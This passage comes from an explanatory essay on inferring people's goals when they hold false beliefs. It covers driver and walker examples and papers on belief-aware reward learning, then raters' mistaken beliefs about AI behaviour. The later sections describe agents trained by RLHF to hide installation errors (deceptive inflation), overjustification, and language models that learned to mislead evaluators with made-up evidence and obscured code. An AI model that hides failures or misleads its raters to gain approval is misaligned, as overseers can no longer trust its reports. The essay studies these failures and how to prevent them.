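In the constructed example, the system had two explanations for the driver's trips. The designer now adds a third, "wants speed, thinks the bridge is often closed", in which the driver mistakenly believes the closure rate is 35%. The total prior for "wants speed" stays at 90%, but the designer splits it into 63% for a driver who knows the true rate and 27% for one who has it wrong. The prior for "wants scenery" stays at 10%.

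| Evidence so far | Speed, accurate belief | Speed, false belief | Scenery | "Wants speed" in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 27% | 10% | 90% |
| One valley trip | 19% | 59% | 22% | 78% |
| Three valley trips | 0.4% | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Six valley trips | under 0.01% | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Three valley trips, then one choice of a plain 15-minute road over a scenic 30-minute one | 0.5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |

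After three valley trips, the two-hypothesis system gave "wants speed" a probability of 2%. The new system gives it 73%, and more valley trips don't change that figure. The trips rule out a driver who wants speed and knows the closure rate, but they don't distinguish between the other two explanations, because both predict the valley road 88% of the time. The 73% depends only on the ratio of those two explanations' priors, 27 to 10. A designer who thought false beliefs were rare and gave this one a prior of 3% would get a long-run figure of 23% from the same trips.

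The last row adds a choice that his belief about closures can't affect, like the earlier one between the motorway and the coast road. Choosing the plain road once multiplies the odds on speed by about 7.4. Even the designer who started at 3% would reach about 94% after two such choices.

The algebra shows why. As before, q is the closure rate the driver believes in and w the value of the views to him in minutes. Taking the valley road 88% of the time means that he counts it as 15 minutes better, so

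(10 + 100q) − (30 − w) = 15, or 100q + w = 35

Observing more valley trips gives a more precise estimate of this sum but doesn't separate its parts. A belief of 20% with views worth 15 minutes would also fit. The choice between the plain road and the scenic road depends on w alone. If he takes the plain road 88% of the time, w is zero, and the first equation gives q = 35%.

Evidence can separate a belief from a goal if it comes from a situation where only one of them affects the choice. Which situation works depends on the explanations being compared. Observing the driver on the plain road would not test the earlier alternative, "dislikes bridges", but putting up a sign at the fork showing that the bridge is open today would. After seeing the sign, a driver who only wants speed would cross 94% of the time, while one who dislikes bridges enough to explain the valley trips would cross 21% of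 the time.

The belief model also gives the system a reason to ask the driver, "How often do you think the bridge is closed?" After three valley trips, the system predicts that a driver who wants speed would answer "35%" and one who wants scenery would answer "5%". If the driver answers truthfully, the question is worth about 4 minutes on the next trip. The uncertainty-only system valued the question at zero.

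### What one walk can show

Evans and colleagues applied joint inference to their walkers' short trips through a small grid of streets. Each hypothesis specifies the utility of each restaurant to the walker, the probability the walker assigns to each restaurant being open, how impatient the walker is, whether the walker foresees temptation, and how random the walker's choices are. The algorithm starts with uniform priors over these and calculates how well each combination predicts the observed steps.

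In one of the walks, the walker detours past the closed noodle shop to the vegetarian café. If the walker strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, the route makes sense only if the walker also likes noodles a lot. Otherwise, the route is no evidence of a taste for noodles, and the walker either was trying to avoid the doughnut shop or took the route by chance. The posterior captures this link between belief and desire but does not settle which explanation is right, much as the valley trips did not settle the driver's case.

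Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges. They showed one of two walks to 71 people, who did not know whether the walker was well informed, and sorted their written explanations into categories that matched parts of the model. For both walks, the model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the café. These people favoured temptation, so they too explained similar walks differently when they knew what the walker knew.

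A third test used three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at a café. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because it could attribute the doughnut trips to temptation. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Among 50 human judges, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. These comparisons show that the algorithm's inferences about simple errands roughly match people's, but not that either set of inferences is correct, since the walkers were invented. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

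### Learning the belief from known goals

If the driver were known to be rushing to catch a train, the system could set w to zero, and a valley trip would then be evidence only about his belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this approach for beliefs about dynamics. They first watch a person perform tasks with assigned goals and infer what the person thinks the controls do. They then hold that belief model fixed while inferring the person's goals in new tasks.

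Their algorithm searches for believed dynamics, T_b, under which the observed actions look sensible. The value of an action to the person has to satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], with s′ drawn from T_b(s′ | s, a)

where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) is a softened version of the best value available in s. The person then chooses actions in proportion to exp Q(s, a). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, T is the real dynamics and the algorithm adjusts R. Here R is known and the algorithm adjusts T_b.

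A single known goal is not enough to identify the person's beliefs, because the algorithm can explain any action as one the person expects to lead straight to that goal. With several goals, one set of beliefs has to explain all the behaviour. Reddy and colleagues also try limiting T_b to outcomes that some action could bring about, which helps when the person's confusion is consistent, as with swapped buttons, but has mixed effects otherwise.

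Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated user in a 7-by-7 grid whose buttons were scrambled, so that "left" might move the user down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the user's rewards on its own, but recovered them accurately when given the beliefs the method had learned. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their own algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards too, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

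Twelve people then played Lunar Lander. The researchers knew which of nine landing sites was the goal of each attempt. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. From their attempts, the algorithm inferred a slower version of the game, in which their actions would have been closer to optimal. Whenever a player pressed a button, the system used this inferred version to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then fired whichever thrusters would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

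The improvement is good evidence that the inferred model captured something real about the players, but weaker evidence that it captured a belief. Slow reflexes could also explain the crashes, as in Hong and colleagues' study of the same game. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Telling such a player about gravity would change little. The researchers also used the study to assist players, not to learn what they wanted, so only the simulation shows the method recovering a reward function.

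The approach assumes that a person has the same beliefs in the known tasks and the new ones. That seems reasonable for someone who has practised with a remote-controlled arm and still finds it awkward. It is less reasonable for the driver, who may change his mind about the bridge between the day he catches the train and the day the system chooses his route.

### Estimating both from ratings

Most people have no assigned goal, so a machine will often have to estimate both their goals and their beliefs from the same feedback. Gong and Zhang (2020) do this in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, using ratings of a robot's behaviour. In one example, a vacuum cleaner stays out of the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty, and a machine that assumes the owner does know will misread the rating.

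In their model, the rater imagines the best behaviour for the robot, given the rater's goals and the rater's idea of what the robot's actions do. The rating depends on how closely the real behaviour matches. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in the imagined behaviour, a sequence of n steps gets

rating = highest rating × [π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

The algorithm starts with a prior over goals and a prior over believed dynamics, then searches for the combination that best explains the ratings. The simulated grid had 49 squares and four actions per square, so the believed dynamics alone consisted of 196 probability distributions.

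One corner of the grid had a reward of 5 points and another a penalty of 5. The simulated raters either had "up" and "down" reversed or had all four directions wrong. The table shows the distance between each method's inferred rewards and the true rewards (lower is better).

| Method | Up and down reversed | All directions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's joint estimate | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| An earlier joint method, adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 17.6 |
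| Gong and Zhang's method with beliefs fixed at the truth | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.3 | 28.0 |

The two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were accurate converged on the opposite of the true preferences. In the reversed case, for example, a rater who wants the robot at the bottom of the grid and thinks "up" moves it down will praise the action "up". A machine that assumes the rater knows what "up" does will infer that the rater wants the robot at the top.

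Gong and Zhang also ran a small study with real raters, in which a robot fetches coffee and may carry an umbrella when it rains. The umbrella keeps the robot dry but can make it spill. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot, and another 12 rated a wheeled robot doing the same things. Before rating, the humanoid group thought the umbrella more likely to cause a spill than the wheeled group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The joint method recovered both differences from the ratings alone. A version that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct inferred that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet, the reverse of what they had said.

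This is more encouraging for joint estimation than the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, but the evidence is limited. The simulated raters behaved as the algorithm assumes, and the human study tested the direction of two group differences among 24 people. Gong and Zhang concede that several combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same ratings, and that their priors partly determine which one the algorithm selects.

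Larger problems will need stronger restrictions on what a person might believe. Reddy and colleagues used a belief model with at most seven parameters in their continuous tasks. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers separate rewards for several interacting agents, conditioning its inferences on predictive beliefs estimated from the agents' behaviour. It leaves joint inference of each agent's internal beliefs and rewards to future work. It also warns that demonstrations reveal little about rewards in situations the agents never entered. A person with a false belief may avoid the situations that would be informative.

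### Comparing clips that show what happened

The driver's choice of road reflects what he expects, but his choice between recordings of two finished trips would not, because the recordings show how long each trip took. If the bridge trip took 10 minutes and the valley trip 30, a driver who wants a short trip would pick the bridge recording about 94% of the time, even if he thought the bridge was usually closed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* builds on this advantage of comparisons and extends it to clips that stop before the task is over, where expectations matter again.

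In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. Some people wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. In a made-up version with numbers, the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the treasure earns 10. Clip A shows one step left, to cell 1, and clip B shows two steps right, to cell 4. Clip A has the better score within the clips, −1 against −2, but someone who understands the grid will still prefer B because it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

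Marklund and Van Roy model the person as adding up the rewards in the clip and then adding the value that they expect from the final state onward:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

They call this the bootstrapped return. V contains the person's beliefs and can be wrong.

| Person's belief | Clip A | Clip B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid ends at cell 1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
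| The grid wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

The two people have the same r but make opposite choices. The machine fits r and V as separate functions, using the Boltzmann formula for comparisons, and keeps only r. It can tell r and V apart, for example, when two clips end in the same state. V is then the same for both clips and cancels out, so the choice between them depends on r alone.

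Their Alignment Theorem shows that this works in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between complete futures, including gambles over futures. The second is that the person imagines how events continue after each clip, according to some policy and a set of dynamics that can be false, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the imagined future that follows from it.

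If both axioms hold, some pair (r, V) accounts for all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair, r ranks complete futures as the person does. The machine therefore doesn't need to know the true V or the person's dynamics. The proof shows that what the person imagines affects r only by adding the same constant to every reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two raters shared a goal but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The machine recovered the same reward function from either rater's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Learning slowed considerably when the researchers gave expectations more weight in the raters' choices, and sped up when every clip ended in the same state.

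The theorem does not cover several kinds of false belief. Its second axiom requires the person to expect the effects of any clip to fade in the long run, which excludes someone who thinks one wrong step does permanent damage. The person must also see what happens in the clip. This rules out a rater who can't see part of what the machine did, and who may therefore be wrong about the clip itself as well as about what follows.

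The most serious gap is that people may judge decisions instead of results. The driver might watch a recording of a quick bridge trip and think that whoever drove it was reckless and got lucky. If he rates the trips on that basis, he is comparing 45 expected minutes with 30, and his false belief affects the data again. His ratings would then follow the advantage model that Dandekar and colleagues adapted. Marklund and Van Roy show that their own method and the two older ones they compare it with all fail when such raters are wrong about the dynamics. They tested no human raters, so it remains open how often people judge this way. Asking "Which result would you rather have?" may work better than asking "Which is better?"

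### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

All these methods assume something about how people get from goals and beliefs to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes everything else that determines behaviour, such as biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. The machine observes only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

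Any behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour whatever the person wants. Being cautious doesn't solve the problem, because whatever the machine does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Further observation wouldn't help either, because the result holds even when the machine has complete knowledge of the behaviour.

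The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They give three explanations that do well by this measure and are plainly absurd. Applied to the driver, they would be:

- He wants nothing, and simply has a rule that produces his behaviour.
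- He wants to perform exactly the actions he performs, each for its own sake.
- He wants to avoid performing those actions, and always does the thing he wants least.

Each adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, since any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. An account that people would find reasonable, with ordinary goals and particular human weaknesses, is likely to be longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account also gives another explanation of about the same length. For example, the driver who wants to arrive quickly becomes one who wants to arrive late and reliably picks the road he thinks is wrong for that goal.

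The formal result depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and argue that the conclusion should hold for any reasonable language, though there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

The driver's choice on the plain road showed whether he valued speed or scenery only under the calculation's assumption that he tends to choose what he thinks is better. The mirror-image driver makes the same choices in the valley, on the plain road and at the sign, so no test of this kind could tell the two apart. The question is whether the assumptions needed to rule him out are hard to justify.

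Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies when the reasoning process is unknown. If the machine knows how people turn goals and beliefs into ratings, it can no longer explain the data by inventing a new kind of reasoning. This does rule out the mirror image, but the valley trips show that different combinations of goals and beliefs can still explain the same data, even under an ordinary kind of reasoning.

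Giving people known tasks narrows the problem further, provided that they pursue the goals they are given. So does asking them what they believe, as Gong and Zhang did before collecting ratings. The theorem covers answers too, because they are also behaviour, so learning from them still requires assuming that people usually report their beliefs honestly and accurately. That assumption seems reasonable for a question about a bridge.

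To make it possible to infer preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann propose building into the machine the assumptions people share about how minds work. They argue that people must share such assumptions because they often judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it. Human judges agreed with the algorithm of Evans and colleagues, which is a little evidence that shared assumptions exist and that a program can contain them. But that agreement was about errands among a handful of restaurants. People who agree that a walker was hungry may still disagree sharply about whether a stranger's vote or medical decision rests on a mistake, and a designer would have to choose between their views before the machine received any data.

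### After the inference

Even if the machine correctly infers both the person's beliefs and their goals, the person remains mistaken (the sixth premise). The navigation system can be 95% sure that the driver wants to arrive quickly and overestimates closures, and he may still stop it on the way to the bridge.

The Lunar Lander study shows how well a machine can work around a person's false belief without correcting it. With assistance, players' agreement that they intuitively understood the game's physics rose from 4.58 to 6.00, although the physics had not changed. The system translated their commands so that the craft moved more as they expected. Reddy and colleagues didn't test what the players had learned about the real controls, and a player who came to rely on the translation might do no better without it.

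Gong and Zhang leave for future work the question of how a system should use a belief it has inferred. They write that the simplest method is to tell people about their bias and hope that it works. They also mention research on robots that act as people expect whenever feasible, so that people can understand their behaviour. For the driver, that would mean taking the valley road, which adds 15 minutes to each trip and gives him no reason to reconsider his belief. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may never let a machine attempt the action that would show how the world really works. If the driver prevents every trip over the bridge, he can go for years without discovering his error, even if the system has correctly inferred both the error and his goal.

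## When the false belief is about what the AI did

The driver is wrong about the world, but people who rate an AI system can also be wrong about what the system just did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they thought it was holding the ball and gave it good feedback.

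This false belief is about an attempt that has already happened, so it differs from misjudging what a system is able to do. The problem also arises outside robotics. *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out that people rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot read to produce it, and that as tasks get longer, people have time to check less of the work.

### Rating what seems to have happened

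*When Your AIs Deceive You* models a rater who sees only part of the events, a situation known as partial observability. Let s be everything that happened, o the part the rater sees, and G(s) the total reward of s under the rater's objective. The rater has a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each possible course of events after seeing o, and scores what they see by its expected value:

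score(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The Boltzmann formula converts these scores into the probability that the rater prefers one episode to the other. Ordinary RLHF has no term for B, so it treats the score as the value of what really happened. Training then pushes the system towards whatever looks best to the rater.

The paper defines two ways this goes wrong, deceptive inflation and overjustification. A rater overestimates an episode if its score is higher than its real value, and underestimates it if the score is lower. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the policy that earns the most real reward, it makes the rater overestimate more on average and also gets a higher average score. It shows overjustification if it makes the rater underestimate less than that policy does but earns less real reward. The paper compares overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly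 meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

The paper proves that if none of the policies RLHF would choose is truly best, and the same events always look the same to the rater, then each of these policies shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. "Deceptive" here means that training has favoured behaviour that gives raters false beliefs. It doesn't imply that the system intends anything.

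### An agent that hides its errors

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. The agent earns 1 point for the driver and another 10 if it installs CUDA successfully. It loses 5 points if the attempt fails, or 6 if it also hides the error message. The rater sees only a log of messages.

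If the log shows only the driver, either the agent stopped there or CUDA failed and the agent hid the error. A rater who thinks these are equally likely scores this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A log that shows the failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the agent's score by 2 points, although it lowers the real value by 1.

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's three sensible plans compare as follows:

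| Plan | Real average value | Average score from the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the plan that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 points per attempt on average. The rater scores the silent log higher than the open failure whenever they think the chance of a hidden failure is below 5/6, so even a fairly suspicious rater would reward hiding errors.

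After training, the agent always tries to install CUDA, so a silent log always means a hidden failure. The rater's 50% estimate may have been about right while the agent was still trying different things, but training has made it false. According to the paper, the gap between scores and real values would disappear if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects. Such a rater could give correct feedback on average without seeing anything. Missing information is therefore harmful here because the rater fills it in with a false belief about what the agent does.

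Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best plan is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure scores the log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. The agent can get a better average score, −2.5, by trying CUDA and logging the likely failure. The real average value of that plan is also −2.5, so the agent engages in overjustification, giving up 3.5 points to show the rater that it isn't hiding a failure.

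With odds of success this low, ordinary RLHF can't learn to stop after installing the driver, whatever the rater believes about silent logs. Trying to install CUDA while hiding errors produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, so it always scores higher on average.

### When the rater's beliefs are known exactly

A designer who knew B could include it in the reward model and look for an objective that explains the scores given what the rater believes. Even then, the objective may not be identifiable. In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages. The rater's score for this log gives only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is.

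Suppose the rater thinks success with error messages on and success with them off are equally likely. Each is actually worth 10 points, but the rater's scores would fit just as well if the first were worth 0 and the second 20. If the reward model learns these values and CUDA works half the time, the agent expects 8 points from turning off the messages and −1.5 from leaving them on. It would therefore hide its errors even though the designer had modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

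In another example from the paper, the rater's scores do identify the objective. An agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation logs only errors, so an empty log means that it either succeeded or never ran. Under ordinary RLHF, if the rater is 90% sure that an empty log means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy because skipping it still earns most of the credit. If the rater is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not see.

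A reward model that includes these beliefs can recover the true values. It calculates the value of Python alone by comparing a log that shows Python followed by a failed NumPy installation with a log that shows only the failure. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success and scores the silent log 4.5 points above Python alone, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than Python alone.

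The researchers tested two settings of each example with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that used the rater's exact beliefs found it in three of the four settings. The failure was in one of the two CUDA settings. The scores don't identify the objective in either of them, and the researchers attribute the success in the other to luck. They also describe a case in which an objective that fits the scores perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. If the scores identify the objective, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result.

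### Features and their believed strengths

In practice, no rater assigns a probability to every possible course of events behind a log of thousands of lines. Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or whether a program has a security hole. Each episode e has a real strength λᵢ(e) for each feature i, and the rater's objective gives each feature a value Rᵢ. The real value of the episode is

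G(e) = Σ λᵢ(e) · Rᵢ

After seeing o, the rater has a believed strength εᵢ(o) for each feature. The rating is the value of the features the rater believes are present:

rating(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ

The values Rᵢ are the same in both formulas. A machine that knows the believed strengths can therefore find the values that fit the ratings, then apply them to the real strengths.

In a made-up version of the robot hand example, the rater cares about two features. A grasp is worth 4 points and smooth movement is worth 1, but the machine isn't given these values.

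| Clip | Real strengths (grasp, smooth) | Believed strengths (grasp, smooth) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the hand glides in front of the ball | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 5 |
| B: the hand jerkily grasps the ball | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 4 |

A machine that assumes the rater saw everything correctly infers that smooth movement is worth 5 points and a grasp 4. It would therefore train the hand to glide in front of the ball rather than grasp it clumsily. A machine with the belief model attributes the 5 points for clip A to a grasp and smooth movement together. Clip B shows that a grasp is worth 4 points, which leaves 1 for smooth movement. Clip A has smooth movement but no grasp, so it is worth 1 point.

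If the machine had only clip A, it could infer that the two values add up to 5, but not what each value is. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the ratings leave undecided about the real value of episodes. A belief model is complete if there is no ambiguity, meaning that any values that fit all the ratings also give every possible episode its correct value.

A belief model is complete if the real strengths of every possible episode can be built by adding and subtracting the believed strengths of the rated ones. Here, the real strengths of clip A, (0, 1), equal the believed strengths of A minus those of B, (1, 1) − (1, 0), so A's real value is the difference between the two ratings, 5 − 4 = 1. The rater's mistake does no harm because the belief model includes it and clip B supplies the missing information.

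A feature that the rater never notices does cause trouble. In an example by Lang and Forré, a rater checks four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Since the rater believes that none of them has a hole, the ratings provide no evidence about whether holes are good or bad, and an objective that rewards holes fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the rater does notice a hole, removes the ambiguity even though the rater still misses the earlier one.

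### A substitute for an exact belief model

A designer is unlikely to know exactly which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can be good enough if it covers the true one, meaning that, whatever the rater's objective, some choice of values in the substitute reproduces both the ratings and the real value of every episode. If the substitute is also complete, any values in it that fit the ratings lead to the correct objective. The substitute always has at least as much ambiguity as the true model.

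For the robot hand, suppose the designer uses two different features. The first is the sum of the two strengths, and the second is the grasp strength minus the smoothness strength. The believed strengths are then (2, 0) for clip A and (1, 1) for clip B. The ratings of 5 and 4 imply that the sum is worth 2.5 points per unit and the difference 1.5. The real strengths of clip A are now (1, −1), so its value is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, as before. This works because a linear formula converts the designer's features into the rater's, and the same formula applies to real and believed strengths. A substitute that recorded only the sum would not cover the true model.

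Background knowledge about the objective can also remove ambiguity. In another example by Lang and Forré, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the rater views the grid from below, so the upper and lower squares look alike. If the machine allows a press to have a different value in each position, it might infer that a press is good in one position and bad in its mirror image, because the two values cancel out in the ratings. The designer can remove all the ambiguity by specifying that orientation doesn't matter to the rater and that only presses can earn reward.

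To build covering models in practice, Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The features would be the network's activations, the numbers inside it as it reads a text. Nobody would have to identify the rater's own features, as long as a linear formula could in principle extract them from the activations. Lang and Forré are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activations down into features that people can interpret.

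The machine would first read what the rater saw, and a linear function would learn to predict the ratings from its activations. The machine would then read the full record of what happened, and the same function would estimate the real value. For this to work, the activations in the first step have to represent what the rater believed. Lang and Forré offer three ways to achieve this:

- If the rater lacks information but not skill, the designer can simply give the model the same limited view. The method is then almost the same as ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model reads only what the rater saw while it learns from the ratings.
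- If the rater might misunderstand what they see, the designer can prompt or fine-tune the model to think like a typical human evaluator.
- The designer can use an earlier version of the model from partway through training, which might have the same blind spots as the rater.

Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Researchers can sometimes read the truth from a model's activations even when its output is false, so a model told to think like a human might change its answers without changing its activations. The raters must also notice every kind of problem at least some of the time, or the ambiguity will remain. The paper is theoretical and leaves the question of whether such a model can be built to later experiments.

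### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real raters develop false beliefs about a language model's work as training proceeds. They compared two models of about 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers knew which answers were correct from readers who had worked without a time limit, and which programs were correct from running extensive tests.

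The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Participants rated their confidence that each output was correct, and the researchers counted any rating above 50% as approval. The participants did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

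The question-answering model went through two separate versions of RLHF. One used a reward model trained on human judgements of similar answers, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Rater errors before → after | Wrong outputs approved before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
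| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only tasks the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which tasks it failed can't explain the increase. This pattern resembles deceptive inflation, with the time limit keeping people from checking everything. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so participants weren't trying less hard.

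Wen and colleagues also looked at how the outputs misled people. After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so participants relied more on their own simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of them, but it usually failed the evaluator's first test.

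In the programming experiment, the researchers rewarded models for writing programs that passed the two simplest official tests, rather than training directly on human ratings. They chose this reward because participants in a pilot study relied on simple tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

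In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of this result. After reviewing the code, they concluded that the bugs made the RLHF set-up unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive, but doubt that the original study reveals much about how often standard RLHF teaches models to mislead.

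If the bugs are as serious as claimed, the study still suggests that people can approve more wrong answers when training exploits a flawed reward, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The theory doesn't show this either, because it identifies when RLHF favours misleading behaviour but not how often real training produces it.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's activations. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. This is a reason for caution about Lang and Forré's proposal, which depends on telling from the activations whether an answer is right. But it doesn't test the proposal directly, because the proposal assumes a much more capable model, and a small model that gives a wrong answer may not represent the right one.

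### What the rater still believes

Like the driver, the rater stays mistaken even after the machine accounts for the mistake. The machine may correctly score clip A at only 1 point, but the rater might still approve the robot for use because its hand seemed to grasp the ball.

The sceptical rater in the CUDA example also ends up no better informed. In the simulation, the agent that took the rater's beliefs into account learned to install the driver and stop, which was worth 1 point. But the rater remained 90% sure that a silent log hid a failure and so valued the log at −4.4, which was 5.4 points too low.

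*When Your AIs Deceive You* mentions two measures that could change the rater's belief. Raters could inspect the full record for some episodes, at a higher cost, or ask the system what it did. Asking the system requires a reliable way to get it to report what it knows, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem.

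## What the person would want if they knew the facts

In the robot hand example, a belief model led the machine to value clip A at 1 point, although the rater had given it 5. The lower figure is right because the rater would have given the clip 1 point if they had seen the hand miss the ball. The driver picks the valley road, but he would pick the bridge if he knew how rarely it closes. A person's informed preference is what they would want if they held true beliefs in place of the relevant false ones. A machine that discounts a mistaken signal tries to estimate this preference, and someone who corrects the mistake expects the person to form it. Both approaches therefore work only if the informed person would want something definite.

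### The petrol and the diamond

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. It would be odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. But if he drinks it, his wish for gin and his belief about the bottle explain why, just as they would if the bottle held gin. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he has one and acts rationally given his belief.

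According to Williams, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person wrongly thinks the action would help satisfy it. The petrol case fits both descriptions. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle depends on a false belief. His desire for gin does not, but drinking from this bottle won't satisfy it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives a similar case. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and gives four ways to explain why handing over box A would not help him:

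- Fred would be disappointed with box A and happier with box B.
- If he chose A, he would later wish he had chosen B, but not the other way round.
- He wanted the box with the diamond, and chose A only because he guessed that it was there.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

Both cases are easy because the goal stays fixed and the person is wrong only about how to reach it. The fact in question is simple, and learning it would change nothing else about either man. In the notation from decision theory used earlier, p(s) is how likely a person thinks each state of the world is, and u is how much they like an outcome. To get the informed value of an act x, replace p with a corrected belief p* and keep u the same:

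ν*(x) = Σ p*(s) · u(x(s))

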